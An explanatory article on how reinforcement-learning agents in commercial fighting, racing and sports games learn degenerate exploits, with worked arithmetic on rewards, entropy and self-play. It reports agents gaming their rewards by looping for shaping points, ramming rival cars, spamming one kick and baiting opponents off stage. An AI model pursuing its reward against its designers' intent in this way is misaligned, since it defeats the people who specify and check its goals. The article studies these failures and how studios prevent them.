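# Degenerate exploits of reinforcement-learning agents in commercial games, and how studios keep them from players

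## Learned agents in commercial games and what a degenerate exploit is

Programs control many of the characters in video games, such as the rival cars in a racing game, the goalkeeper in a football game, or the opponent in a fighting game when no human is available. Developers have usually written the rules for these characters' behaviour by hand. In the 2020s a few studios began to train some of them by reinforcement learning instead. A program plays the game repeatedly, a formula scores the results, and the program gradually changes to favour whatever has scored well. Researchers call the program that observes the game and chooses the actions an agent.

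Training raises an agent's score, but a high score doesn't necessarily make the agent a good opponent. An agent can score highly by repeating a single kick that its training partner never blocks, or by ramming other cars off the road. Such strategies are degenerate exploits, and a studio that sells a game with a learned agent has to keep them from reaching players.

### One match as a training problem

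Naruto Mobile, a fighting game from the Chinese company Tencent, is a convenient example because *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail, with formulas, how the game's agent, Shūkai, was trained. DRL is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network makes the choices. Each of two players picks a ninja from a pool of more than 400. A fighter wins by reducing the opponent's health points to zero or, according to *Breaking the mold* (2024), a research paper on the same game, by having more of them left when a 60-second timer runs out.

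At each time step, Shūkai receives an observation made up of data straight from the game, rather than the screen image a human player sees. The data include both fighters' health, the waiting time before each skill is ready again, and any temporary effects in force. They also include shapes that players don't see, called hitboxes and hurt boxes. A hitbox marks the area where an attack can do damage, and a blow lands when it overlaps a hurt box, the area where a character can take damage.

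The agent outputs an action. Shūkai's network picks from several sets of options at once: up or down, left or right, one of the fight buttons (such as a punch, a skill or a defensive substitution) and, for skills that need aiming, one of eight directions. An action mask, a rule that forbids certain actions in certain situations, filters the choice before the game carries it out.

An agent chooses actions from its observations using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In one position, it might give 60% to a punch, 30% to a step back and 10% to the substitution (invented numbers). An untrained policy is close to random button-pressing.

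What improves it is the reward, a number that the agent receives after each step. Shūkai's basic reward is the change in health:

reward = (own health after − own health before) + (opponent's health before − opponent's health after)

The opponent's two terms in the paper's printed formula have the same time index and would cancel out, which is evidently a misprint. In another invented example, a punch that takes 8 points from the opponent earns the agent +8, and a counter-attack that takes 5 points from the agent earns it −5. The reward is multiplied by seven on the last step of the match, so the same punch would earn 56 if it ended the fight. The formula has no term for variety or for the opponent's enjoyment, although Zhang and colleagues also designed rewards for different fighting styles.

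Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less when it is below one. With γ at 0.99, a point of health a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now. After a batch of play, the training algorithm compares each action's result with the average result in that situation, and the difference is called the advantage. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and it limits how far any single update can move the policy. The agent then plays again with the updated policy. Zhang and colleagues used about 9,000 processor cores for one training session, in ten rounds of six or twelve hours.

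No designer judges whether each move makes sense during training. Designers influence the agent beforehand through the reward formula, the choice of training opponents, the list of permitted actions, and the game itself, which determines what each action does. Training can find anything they overlook in these areas.

### How scripted AI differs

In scripted AI, the older method, developers specify the behaviour directly. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American publisher Electronic Arts (EA), describes the usual forms. A finite state machine is a graph of states with triggers that move the character from one to another. For example, the hand-coded goalkeeper in the football game EA SPORTS FC 25 stays in a positioning state until a shot is imminent, then switches to a saving state. The positioning state is itself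 a smaller state machine, with states for cases such as closing the angle between a striker and the goal. A behaviour tree arranges tasks as branches, and control nodes determine which tasks run and in what order.

Both methods produce bad habits, but the habits have different causes and need different fixes. If a scripted goalkeeper keeps making the same silly step, a programmer can look for the rule that produces it, although in a big state machine changing that rule may break something else. The goalkeeper that Sestini and colleagues trained to take over positioning is a network of roughly 300,000 numbers, none of which is a readable rule. To change its behavior, the developers change the reward or the training situations and retrain it.

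The two methods can also be combined in one character. EA's researchers used a network only for the goalkeeper's positioning and kept the rest of the state machine. They recommend this modular arrangement over having a network control the whole character. So "learned agent" often means a learned part of a character that is otherwise scripted.

### Opponents for players, testers for the studio

Studios use learned agents in two ways. Some agents play with or against people, as rivals, goalkeepers or sparring partners. Shūkai is one of these, and Zhang and colleagues wanted it to be challenging but beatable. A degenerate exploit in this kind of agent is a defect in the product.

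Studios use other agents only for internal testing, so players never face them. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to score against the existing goalie AI in a development version of EA's ice hockey game NHL 26. The agent skates as a lone forward, has the same controller inputs as a human, and can act only once every five frames, so that a person could copy any trick it finds. The researchers hope the agent will find exploits, because the studio can then repair the goalie before customers discover the same weakness.

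An agent trained to look for easy goals and an agent trained to be a pleasant opponent would each do the other's job badly. The NHL 26 results are therefore good evidence of what unconstrained training finds, but not of what problems learned agents have caused players.

### What counts as a degenerate exploit

A degenerate exploit is a narrow, repeated strategy that the designers did not intend and that scores well in training but spoils play. A strong combination that an agent often uses alongside other tactics does not qualify, because the agent's strategy is not narrow. A boring tactic that loses is bad play rather than an exploit. More training will usually remove it, whereas training reinforces an exploit because it scores well. People have to judge whether a strategy spoils play, and they can disagree.

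Such strategies can come from a weak training opponent, from a badly written reward or from a bug in the game.

The NHL 26 experiment illustrates the problem of a weak opponent. Fuchs and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning 20 times from different random starting points. Every run converged on one of two shots, nine on a snapshot from the left side of the goal and eleven on a backhand from the right, all from similar positions. The goalie follows the same script throughout, so a spot that it covers badly stays open, and training settles there. Either shot may still be a legitimate way to score, because Fuchs and colleagues do not say which of the strategies they found the studio considers exploits, to avoid teaching them to players.

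Gran Turismo Sophy, the racing agent that Sony AI built for the Gran Turismo series, learned to hit other cars because its reward penalized collisions too lightly. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) recounts that a week before a public race in July 2021, internal tests showed the agent crashing into opponents "on purpose" and blocking aggressively. Testers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the games, replied that such driving would get it disqualified. Within the week, the team changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them. Racing etiquette is hard to write into a reward because it has no precise rulebook, and human stewards judge contact between cars case by case after watching the replay.

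An invented example shows how a bug in the game can lead to an exploit. Suppose that, because of an animator's mistake, one ninja's spinning kick removes the character's hurt box for half a second, and the kick can be used again as soon as that time ends. A fighter who only repeats the kick takes no damage. The best policy is then to keep kicking until the timer runs out, even though the reward formula is sound and however good the training opponent is. Some of EA's hockey agents scored without taking a shot, which may be a real example. This surprised Fuchs and colleagues, but they do not describe it as a bug in the game.

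The distinction is useful because the same symptom can need different repairs. If an agent relies on spinning kicks because its training opponents are weak, it needs better opponents. If the reward function overvalues the kicks, someone has to rewrite it. If the hurt box is missing, the game itself has to be fixed, because human players will discover the kick even if the agent is retrained. These categories can overlap. A scripted goalie with a blind spot is a weak opponent for training a forward, and also a defect for the person responsible for the goalie.

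Two other complaints sound similar but are separate problems. One is that the agent is too strong. Zhang and colleagues warn that less skilled players soon lose interest in an opponent they cannot beat, and Sestini and colleagues call superhuman opponents frustrating. PlayGround.ru's *Нейросеть стала финальным боссом игры* ("The neural network became the game's final boss") describes a hobbyist's bot for a fan-made web version of a Cyberpunk card game. The bot learned the game from millions of matches against copies of itself and reached the top of the rankings with 92 wins and 5 defeats. The server gives it only the information that any opponent at the table sees. The makers took it off the leaderboard and offered it to everyone as an optional opponent, and it still wins about 97% of its matches. An agent like this needs a handicap or a warning label. Shūkai's easier levels, for instance,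 respond later and carry out fewer of the actions they select. A handicap does little against a degenerate exploit, because a fighter that relies on a single kick will keep repeating it even when slowed down.

The other complaint is that players can exploit weaknesses in the agent. Sestini and colleagues worry that people might find a flaw in a learned goalkeeper's behaviour and use it repeatedly to score. In this case a human is using a game exploit, which is a trick that any player, human or learned, can use against the game's rules, physics or computer opponents. Scripted characters have always had such flaws, and a learned one will have its own, probably in less predictable places.

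### Learned agents in released games

By 2026 learned agents had reached many players, but in only a handful of well-documented games. Gran Turismo Sophy has been a permanent feature of Gran Turismo 7 since November 2023. At that time it could drive 340 cars on nine tracks, according to Polyphony Digital's *'Gran Turismo Sophy 2.0' Now Available in Gran Turismo 7!* Players can choose to race against the regular AI instead.

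Shūkai has been in Naruto Mobile since 2022 and had fought more than 500 million matches against players by the time Zhang and colleagues published their paper in 2024. It plays mainly in the lower half of the ranking, where a player looking for a match may face either Shūkai or another person. Zhang and colleagues also report that two other Tencent fighting games, then in development, had adopted the system.

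Embark Studios uses machine learning for the robot enemies in its shooter ARC Raiders, but "literally only for teaching them to walk and navigate the environment", design director Virgil Watkins told PC Gamer in *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning*. Embark's designers write the robots' behaviours and attacks, though some players became convinced that the robots were studying their hiding places.

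EA (2026) also describes goalkeepers in EA SPORTS FC 26 whose positioning comes from reinforcement learning, and EA advertises the feature to customers as "Reinforcement-Learning Positioning" in *FC26 Gameplay*. The research behind it, *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025), reports a save rate 10% better than that of the game's built-in AI. Sestini and colleagues present EA's work on soldiers in the shooter Battlefield 6 as an experiment, so it does not yet count as a commercial use. In that experiment, a soldier with learned movement won 11 of 20 duels against the scripted one.

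These games differ in how much they leave to training, and so in what a degenerate exploit could do to them. Shūkai chooses every punch and Sophy steers the whole car, so either could in principle learn a habit that ruins a match or race. In FC 26, a training fault could put the goalkeeper in the wrong place. If a robot in ARC Raiders repeats one attack too often, the repetition comes from a designer's choices rather than from training.

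## Why training settles on one move or trick

A fighting agent that throws the same kick all match is usually working as trained. The kick scored best against the agent's training opponent, and each update made it a little more likely. A model with only two choices is enough to show how this happens.

### The arithmetic of one kick

Suppose a fighter in training can do one of two things in each exchange of blows: throw a spinning kick, or play a varied game of punches, steps and blocks. Its opponent is a script that never changes. The kick lands 70% of the time and takes 10 points of health from the opponent. When it fails, the counter-attack costs the fighter 4 points. (These numbers are invented, like all the others about the kick.) With health as the reward, the average kick is worth

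0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8

Varied play against the same script is worth 4.0 per exchange.

Call the probability of the kick p. The network doesn't hold p itself. It holds a preference, θ, which can be any number, and converts it to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A preference of 0 gives 50%, and a preference of 2 gives 88%. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of training algorithms, change θ in the direction that raises the expected reward, which here is 5.8p + 4.0(1 − p). That sum grows by 5.8 − 4.0 for each unit of p, and p grows with θ at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two rates gives the average step, apart from a constant that sets the step's size:

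step in θ = p(1 − p)(5.8 − 4.0) = 1.8 p(1 − p)

As long as the fighter still does some of each, p and 1 − p are both positive, so the average update always makes the kick more probable. The same result follows from the advantages. At any p the average exchange is worth 4.0 + 1.8p, so the kick has an advantage of 1.8(1 − p) and varied play has an advantage of −1.8p. Each kick in the training data therefore makes kicking more probable, and each spell of varied play makes varied play less so. Real training estimates these values from noisy samples, so a single update can go the wrong way, but the noise averages out over many updates.

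With the constant set to one, a fighter that starts by kicking 50% of the time kicks 61% of the time after one update, 71% after two and 78% after three. It passes 90% on the seventh update and needs roughly 60 to reach 99%. Each update raises the rate by less than the one before, but none lowers it. The 5.8 doesn't fall however often the fighter kicks, because the script always stops exactly 30% of the kicks.

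A person would not. Once a human player has learned to block the kick, it might land only 20% of the time, and then it is worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2

The kick beats varied play only while it lands more than about 57% of the time (the point where 10q − 4(1 − q) reaches 4.0). Against this player, the gap between the two choices is −5.2 if varied play still averages 4.0, so training against such a player with the same formula would make the fighter kick less. If a studio trains the fighter only against the script and then freezes the policy, the released fighter will keep kicking even when the kick loses reward on average.

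In this example, the narrow policy is the best one against the training opponent. Training can also settle too early on a move that isn't the best even against that opponent. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes how this happens. Once a policy nearly always picks the same action, the agent stops trying the others, so it never collects evidence that one of them might be better.

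### What a bonus for randomness changes

The usual defence against early narrowing is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for being unpredictable. For two choices the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is zero when the fighter always does the same thing and about 0.69 when it splits evenly. Training then maximises the expected reward plus βH, where the weight β sets how much randomness is worth. The average step becomes

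p(1 − p)[1.8 − β ln(p/(1 − p))]

The push towards the kick now stops when the bracket is zero, at p = 1/(1 + e^(−1.8/β)). The fighter still chooses the kick about 86% of the time with a weight of β = 1, and about 97% of the time with β = 0.5.

A heavier bonus would make the kick less frequent, but the same weight would apply in every other situation in the match. Getting the kick down to 60% takes a β of about 4.4. At that weight, the fighter would fail to block a finishing blow about one time in ten, even where blocking is worth 10 points more than not blocking. The bonus discourages correct repetition as well as boring repetition. A penalty for repeating a move is more selective, because it lowers the value of the repeated kick itself.

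The 86% figure depends on counting varied play as a single option. If varied play were ten separate moves, each worth 4.0, the bonus would spread play over more options. At a weight of 1, the kick's share would then drop to about 38%, still six times that of any other move. At a weight of 0.5, it would be 79%.

Average entropy can also be a misleading measure of how varied an agent's play is. Firoiu and colleagues trained agents with 54 possible actions, so choosing completely at random would give an entropy of about 4 (in natural logarithms). Many of the agents played repetitively even though their average entropy stayed above 3. Firoiu and colleagues explain that the choice of action hardly matters on most frames. An attack in Super Smash Bros. Melee can last on the order of seconds and generally can't be called off, so an agent can press buttons at random during one attack and still be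 entirely predictable when it starts the next. The lowest entropy in any situation quickly dropped below 0.5.

This is weaker evidence about the entropy bonus than about the measurement. The learning rule Firoiu and colleagues published subtracts the same constant from every action's advantage. That constant cancels out on average, so it wouldn't encourage randomness unless their code differed from the published rule. EA's hockey experiment avoids this problem because Fuchs and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that rewards entropy by design. All 20 of their baseline runs still settled on one of two shots.

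### Street Fighter II, one decision a second

A real fighting game with a scripted opponent behaves much like the example. An agent normally chooses an action every few frames and holds it until the next choice. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers, 2026) examines whether an agent can learn for itself how long to hold each action.

The agents learned to play Ryu in Street Fighter II, which runs at 60 frames per second, using the software environment described in *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024). They saw only the screen. They gained reward for causing damage, lost reward for taking it, and received a bonus or penalty at the end of the fight. They could combine eight movements with various punches and kicks, or perform Ryu's special moves as single actions. Some agents held every action for a fixed time, while others held actions for a random time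 or a time chosen by a second output of the network. All of them trained for 10 million timesteps, with an entropy weight of 0.01, against the game's own scripted Ryu at varying difficulty, and then played 100 test games against him.

| How long the agent held each action | Games won out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 4 frames (0.07 seconds) | 74 |
| 8 frames | 89 |
| 16 frames | 100 |
| 60 frames (1 second) | 100 |
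| Random, 4 to 16 frames | 80 |
| Agent's choice, 4 to 8 frames | 77 |
| Agent's choice, 4 to 16 frames | 83 |
| Agent's choice, 4 to 16 or 32 frames | 100 |

An agent that made only one decision per second won every game, even though it was too slow to react to anything in a fighting game. The agents that could choose their own timing also mostly chose to hold each action for a long time. They did so however close the opponent was and however much health they had left, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a player who needs to respond. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the button presses and found that the agent repeated the same actions with little variety, and tended to settle on one special move at a time.

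Nguyen and colleagues conclude that all the game's built-in opponents are open to strategies that repeat one action or a small set of actions, but in discussing their results they claim only that the opponents "may be" open to them. The evidence for "all" is that an agent trained from scratch against any one of the characters could reach a 100% win rate. However, the detailed plots of repeated moves come from one type of agent, so the claim that repetition beat every character is a reasonable inference that they don't document case by case.

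Strategies that beat one scripted opponent usually failed against others. The agent that made one decision a second never lost to Ryu and beat Ken 70% of the time, but it won none of its 20 games against each of seven of the other characters, out of eleven. The agent with 16-frame holds won 60% of its games against Bison, the hardest opponent, and at most 5% against each of the others. Twenty games per pairing is a small sample, but the differences are large.

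Additional training against a new character helped unevenly. One agent's win rate rose from 60% to 100% against Chun-Li but fell from 10% to 5% against Ken, a difference of a single game. When Nguyen and colleagues moved an agent through the whole cast in sequence, it switched from its most-used special move to another as the opponent changed. These runs had only a fifth of the original training time and smaller updates, so the failures may not be due to the old habit.

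Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why long holds would make such strategies easier to learn: exploration and credit assignment. Exploration means coming across a good strategy in the first place. If a trick consists of doing the same thing for a full second, an untrained agent that decides once a second, choosing at random among the 48 combinations of movement and attack, will hit on it one time in 48. An agent that decides every 4 frames has to make the same choice 15 times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁵. The real difference is smaller, because an attack continues once it has begun and training can build up repetition gradually, but the trick is still easier to find with long holds.

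Credit assignment means working out which decision earned a reward. If a kick lands one second after the agent started it, an agent with long holds has made only one decision in that time, so that decision gets the credit. An agent with short holds has made 15 decisions that could have earned the reward. The discount factor adds to the second agent's difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues set it at 0.94, and if it applies once per decision, as it usually does, a reward one second away keeps 94% of its value for the agent with long holds and about 40% for the agent with short holds.

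The agents with 60-frame holds may also have done better partly because they had more practice. If a timestep in these experiments is one decision, as is common, they saw 15 times as much fighting during training as the agents with 4-frame holds.

A studio that uses an entropy bonus will lose the variety it preserved in training if the game selects actions as these tests did. In 99% of its decisions, the trained agent took the most probable action instead of drawing one at random according to the policy's probabilities. Under that rule, a fighter that kicks 86% of the time in training will kick practically every time.

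### Rewards that an agent can collect again

A badly designed reward can produce a loop even without a weak opponent. An untrained agent rarely wins, so it may play for a long time before it learns anything from winning. Li and colleagues found that their algorithms couldn't learn to fight well from wins and losses alone, so they added rewards for damage. Adding smaller rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. It goes wrong when the agent can earn a small reward, undo whatever earned it, and earn it again.

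Suppose the designer of the kicking fighter wants it to be more aggressive and adds 3 points each time it steps from far away to close range, with no penalty for stepping back. The fighter can then step in and out repeatedly, earning 3 points every two steps. If an exchange of blows takes six steps, this earns 9 points in the time that kicking earns 5.8, and it is also safer as long as the fighter stays out of reach.

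The best-known loop of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent whose reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

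DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. That is a fair reading of the game's design, but OpenAI rewarded the agent only for its score, so there was no separate reward for finishing that the targets could distract it from.

Some shaping rewards are safe, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising it is. When the agent moves from s to a new situation s′, the added reward must be

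F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A shaping reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. Let the potential be 3 at close range and 0 far away, with γ at 0.99. Stepping in earns 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97. Stepping out earns 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3, and because that comes one step later, it counts for −2.97. The dance is worth exactly nothing.

The same cancellation happens over a whole match. Shaping adds each situation's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start) remains. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the match, this leaves −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) explains the proof in terms of a single decision. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a situation by the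 same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best.

Klassen also gives an example in which a small extra reward breaks the guarantee. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Adding 3 points for each step in the right direction makes a forward step worth +2, while a backward step still loses 1. Stepping forward and back therefore gains 1 point, so with no discounting, an agent that does this for long enough outscores one that goes to the goal. The same problem appeared in a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

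According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a reward of any other form may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows something more about the game. Many such rewards are harmless in a particular game, but there is no general guarantee that they will be.

The guarantee is also limited to preserving whatever policy was best before the shaping. If the best policy against a fixed script is to kick forever, shaping that meets the guarantee leaves the fighter kicking forever. Such shaping wouldn't have fixed the boat's behavior either, because the underlying score in that game was the wrong goal.

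Naruto Mobile's basic reward, the change in the two fighters' health, is already close to the safe form. Its potential is the agent's health minus the opponent's. An agent can't collect the same damage twice, because if the opponent heals, the agent loses the points it had gained. Loops are therefore more likely to come from a bonus added to encourage some style of fighting than from the basic reward.

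### Luring the computer off the stage

In Super Smash Bros. Melee, a Nintendo game from 2001, a player scores by sending the opponent out of bounds. Firoiu and colleagues gave their agents +1 for each knockout and −1 for being knocked out, with a small reward for damage dealt and an equal penalty for damage taken. They trained two kinds of agent against the game's own computer opponent at its highest difficulty. The actor-critic agents adjusted the probabilities of actions, much as in the kick example. The Q-learning agents estimated how much future reward each action would bring and favoured the actions with the highest estimates.

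Both the actor-critics and the Q-learners beat the computer and reached similar average rewards within a day. The actor-critics attacked and counter-attacked roughly as people do, but the Q-learners consistently learned a stranger tactic. They moved to the edge of the stage and let the computer begin a string of two attacks. The first attack hit, which gave the agent a small penalty. The second missed and carried the computer's character off the stage, which earned the agent the full reward for a knockout.

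Firoiu and colleagues call the tactic "fairly impressive", and it is cleverer than repeating a kick, since the agent has to accept a small loss to set up a larger gain. Like the repeated kick, though, it works only on an opponent that keeps making the same fatal attack no matter how often it has died that way. The two kinds of agent earned about the same reward, so someone had to watch them play to spot the trick. Firoiu and colleagues don't establish why one algorithm found it and the other didn't, but runs of the same algorithm varied little, so the difference was probably not just luck.

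Firoiu and colleagues thought neither kind of agent would have challenged even a weak tournament player, because the computer opponent doesn't fight the way experienced people do. They therefore continued with the actor-critic and switched to self-play, training the agent against its own older versions. After two weeks, it came out ahead of all ten ranked players whose results they list. It had a large advantage in reaction time, 33 milliseconds against more than 200 for a human. But when one player crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent did not attack, behaved oddly and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspect that its older versions had never used a tactic like the player's.

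### Going in circles in self-play

Self-play removes the cause of the original kicking habit. The opponent is a copy of the agent that is also learning, so it learns to block. Once the kick lands less than 57% of the time, training pushes θ in the opposite direction, but the agent can then settle on another habit that is just as narrow.

Fighting games often work like rock-paper-scissors. A block stops a kick, a throw beats a block, and a kick beats an attempted throw. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a paper on an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how self-play goes wrong. If the current agent favours rock, its successor learns paper. The next one learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Every version beats the one before it, so a chart of wins against the latest opponent looks like steady progress. But the agent can no longer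 beat its older versions and is no stronger than when it started.

The simplest form of self-play is especially prone to this. *InnateCoder* (2025) describes it as iterated best response, in which each new policy trains to beat only the latest one. In the kick triangle, a studio that stopped such a run would get an agent that always kicks, always blocks or always throws, depending on when the run stopped.

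The standard improvement is fictitious play, in which each new policy is trained against a mixture of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors the mixture approaches an even three-way split, which is the Nash equilibrium, the point where neither player can gain by changing strategy. But the individual choices can come in longer and longer runs of the same move. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) gives the sequence when ties always go to the same move: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, nine papers, eleven scissors and so on, with each run two longer than the last. After 900 rounds the tally is nearly even, at 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, but the next 61 choices are all rock.

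Which policy a studio puts in the game therefore matters a great deal. An opponent that draws at random from the whole history of policies would be hard to predict, while the newest policy alone would play rock.

Averaging doesn't always work either. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that fictitious play fails to reach equilibrium in some games, using a game much like rock-paper-scissors. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), learning in Shapley's game settles into a stable cycle of six steps. His game isn't zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain isn't always the other's loss. The averages do converge in a fight scored only by who wins, which is zero-sum. But Li and colleagues point out that adding rewards for damage can make a fighting game non-zero-sum, so the reward shaping that makes learning possible may also remove the guarantee that the averages converge.

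Circling isn't inevitable. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments of *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), one gradient-based method followed a spiralling path and was still among the fastest to reach equilibrium. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that self-play can converge in principle if each round of training finds a true best response. But it adds that learning can stall even in games without a rock-paper-scissors triangle, because training gets stuck or the network can't represent the strategy it needs.

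It is harder to tell how much of this happens in full-sized fighting games. When Li and colleagues trained pairs of Street Fighter II agents directly against each other, the agents' ratings rose and then wobbled around a peak, while the ratings of agents trained against a stored population kept climbing. The wobble would fit circling, but Li and colleagues attribute it only to possible optimisation problems. None of their five methods produced an agent without exploitable weaknesses. A fresh agent trained only to beat a frozen one eventually won between 88% and 100% of the time on average, and human testers could beat the agents fairly consistently by guarding and timing low kicks well.

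DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play was not enough for StarCraft II, so it moved to league training, which adds agents trained only to expose the main agent's flaws. Its explanation of why training narrows to a few strategies also applies to fighting games. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so training concentrates on those. The agent keeps playing the neglected ones badly and losing with them, and each loss makes it less likely to practise them.

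## What exploits cost players and studios

An agent that keeps throwing the same kick can spoil a match. Players lose repeatedly to an opponent that looks stupid until they work out how to block the kick, and then they win every time without any challenge.

In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that their Street Fighter II agents settled on crouching kicks or jumping kicks in self-play and never learned the harder special moves. They think players enjoy close matches, varied opponents and opponents who use advanced techniques, and find it humiliating to lose easily to someone who uses none of those techniques. Losing to a degenerate exploit would therefore be more annoying than losing to a strong opponent, because the player sees nothing worth learning.

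These are hypotheses, based on industry studies and on Wang and colleagues' own experience as players. Their user test doesn't settle whether the hypotheses are true. Six people each played five matches against agents that a language model had picked for them and five against agents picked at random. They enjoyed the first set more but rated the two sets about equally for diversity, probably because both came from the same varied collection. The researchers ran no significance tests on so small a sample. A direct test would have people play a repetitive agent and a varied one that win equally often, so that a difference in strength couldn't explain the players' reactions.

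Wang and colleagues trained one agent in the collection to spam a few buttons, as an opponent for beginners. This isn't a degenerate exploit, because the designers wanted the behavior, and beginners may welcome an opponent whose moves are easy to predict.

### Practice against a bad partner

Repetition can also teach players the wrong habits. In the triangle of kick, block and throw, always blocking is the best plan against an agent that only kicks. The same habit wins a third of exchanges, loses a third and draws the rest against a person who mixes the three moves evenly. A person who notices the habit will throw every time and win every exchange.

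This matters for Shūkai because Tencent uses it mainly as a training partner. Zhang and colleagues tracked the agent's Elo rating, a score that rises with wins and falls with losses, using a sample of 40 million matches. Over 30 days, the beginner version's rating fell by 9% and the intermediate version's also fell, but the advanced version's did not. Zhang and colleagues take the falls as evidence that players became more skilful.

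That may be right, but the ratings would also fall if players had only learned Shūkai's particular patterns of play. Zhang and colleagues tracked the agent's rating, not the progress of individual players, so their result fits both explanations. Checking whether the same players also did better against other people would distinguish the two.

### The retention test in Naruto Mobile

Bored or annoyed players can stop playing. Studios measure this with retention, the share of players who return a given number of days after they start. Zhang and colleagues report that Naruto Mobile's retention was over 50% the next day, over 20% after seven days and over 10% after thirty. In their A/B test, which gave different groups of players different versions of the game, retention grew by 4% on average and 5% at most.

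It is unclear whether these figures are relative percentages or percentage points, and the difference is large. Suppose 30-day retention ended at 10%. A relative gain of 4% would mean it started at about 9.6%, so the studio kept roughly 4,000 more of every million new players. A gain of four percentage points would mean it started at 6%, so the studio kept 40,000 more.

The paper also omits the group sizes, the dates and any margin of error. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs roughly 100,000 players in each group to detect the smaller gain reliably, but only about 700 to detect the larger one. A game with more than 100 million registered users has more than enough players for either test.

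It is also unclear what the comparison group played against. The paper's introduction attributes the gain to Shūkai's human-like behaviour, while its conclusion attributes it to adding Shūkai as a whole. The comparison group may have played against a less human-like version, an older scripted opponent or only people. The test is therefore modest evidence that a well-behaved agent can help to keep players. It doesn't show how many would leave because of an exploit, since neither group is described as having faced one.

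### Weak bots in PUBG: Battlegrounds

PUBG: Battlegrounds is a shooter in which dozens of players fight to be the last alive. In 2020 its developers began adding computer-controlled players, or bots, to some matches. Less skilled players had become frustrated because experienced opponents often eliminated them early, according to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026). Many players hated the idea. The TechRadar opinion piece *PUBG is dying* described a consensus that "bots simply have to go".

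Yet people played more after the bots arrived. Playing time rose by about 50% and team play by 28%, according to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026). These figures come from *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, a study by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu. Its *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”* describe data on 3,798 people who played the PC version over 36 weeks between December 2019 and August 2020. The researchers compared the change in each person's play after their first match with bots to the change over the same weeks among people who met no bots.

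Nobody assigned players to the bots at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Their habits followed similar paths in the weeks before the first meeting, which makes this less of a concern. In the week of that meeting, the share of matches played with friends jumped by 33 percentage points, and it stayed 8 to 11 points higher for the next eight weeks. Part of the first jump probably comes from the method, because a person has to be playing that week to meet a bot.

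The appendices give estimates close to 0.5 for the logarithm of playing time and 0.28 for the logarithm of time spent with friends. The university's 28% therefore seems to describe time with friends, not the number of matches, for which the estimate is only 0.09. Many players have weeks with no play, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers commonly add one to every value first. According to the appendices, this makes such percentages unreliable. A method that handles zeros properly gives 78% more matches overall and 83% more with friends. The gain was about a quarter of a match per week, or one extra match a month.

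The study also covered the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the researchers adjusted for the number of American cases instead of for each week separately, the estimate for playing time dropped from about 0.5 to 0.28. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the method.

The PUBG study didn't test a degenerate exploit, since the researchers didn't vary how repetitive the bots were or give them a trick that wins. The bots were deliberately weak. Their average distance when eliminating opponents was 2.7 metres, shorter than that of 92.5% of players. The study does show that a change of opponents can alter how much people play, and that angry reactions beforehand are a poor guide to what players will do.

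An exploit that beats beginners might well discourage them from playing, because it would bring back the early defeats that led the developers to add bots. All ten players the researchers interviewed said they would be more inclined to continue after several matches with eliminations than after several with none, though the question was hypothetical. In a multiplayer racing game, AI opponents discouraged players compared with rule-based ones, and on average players became less engaged and performed worse.

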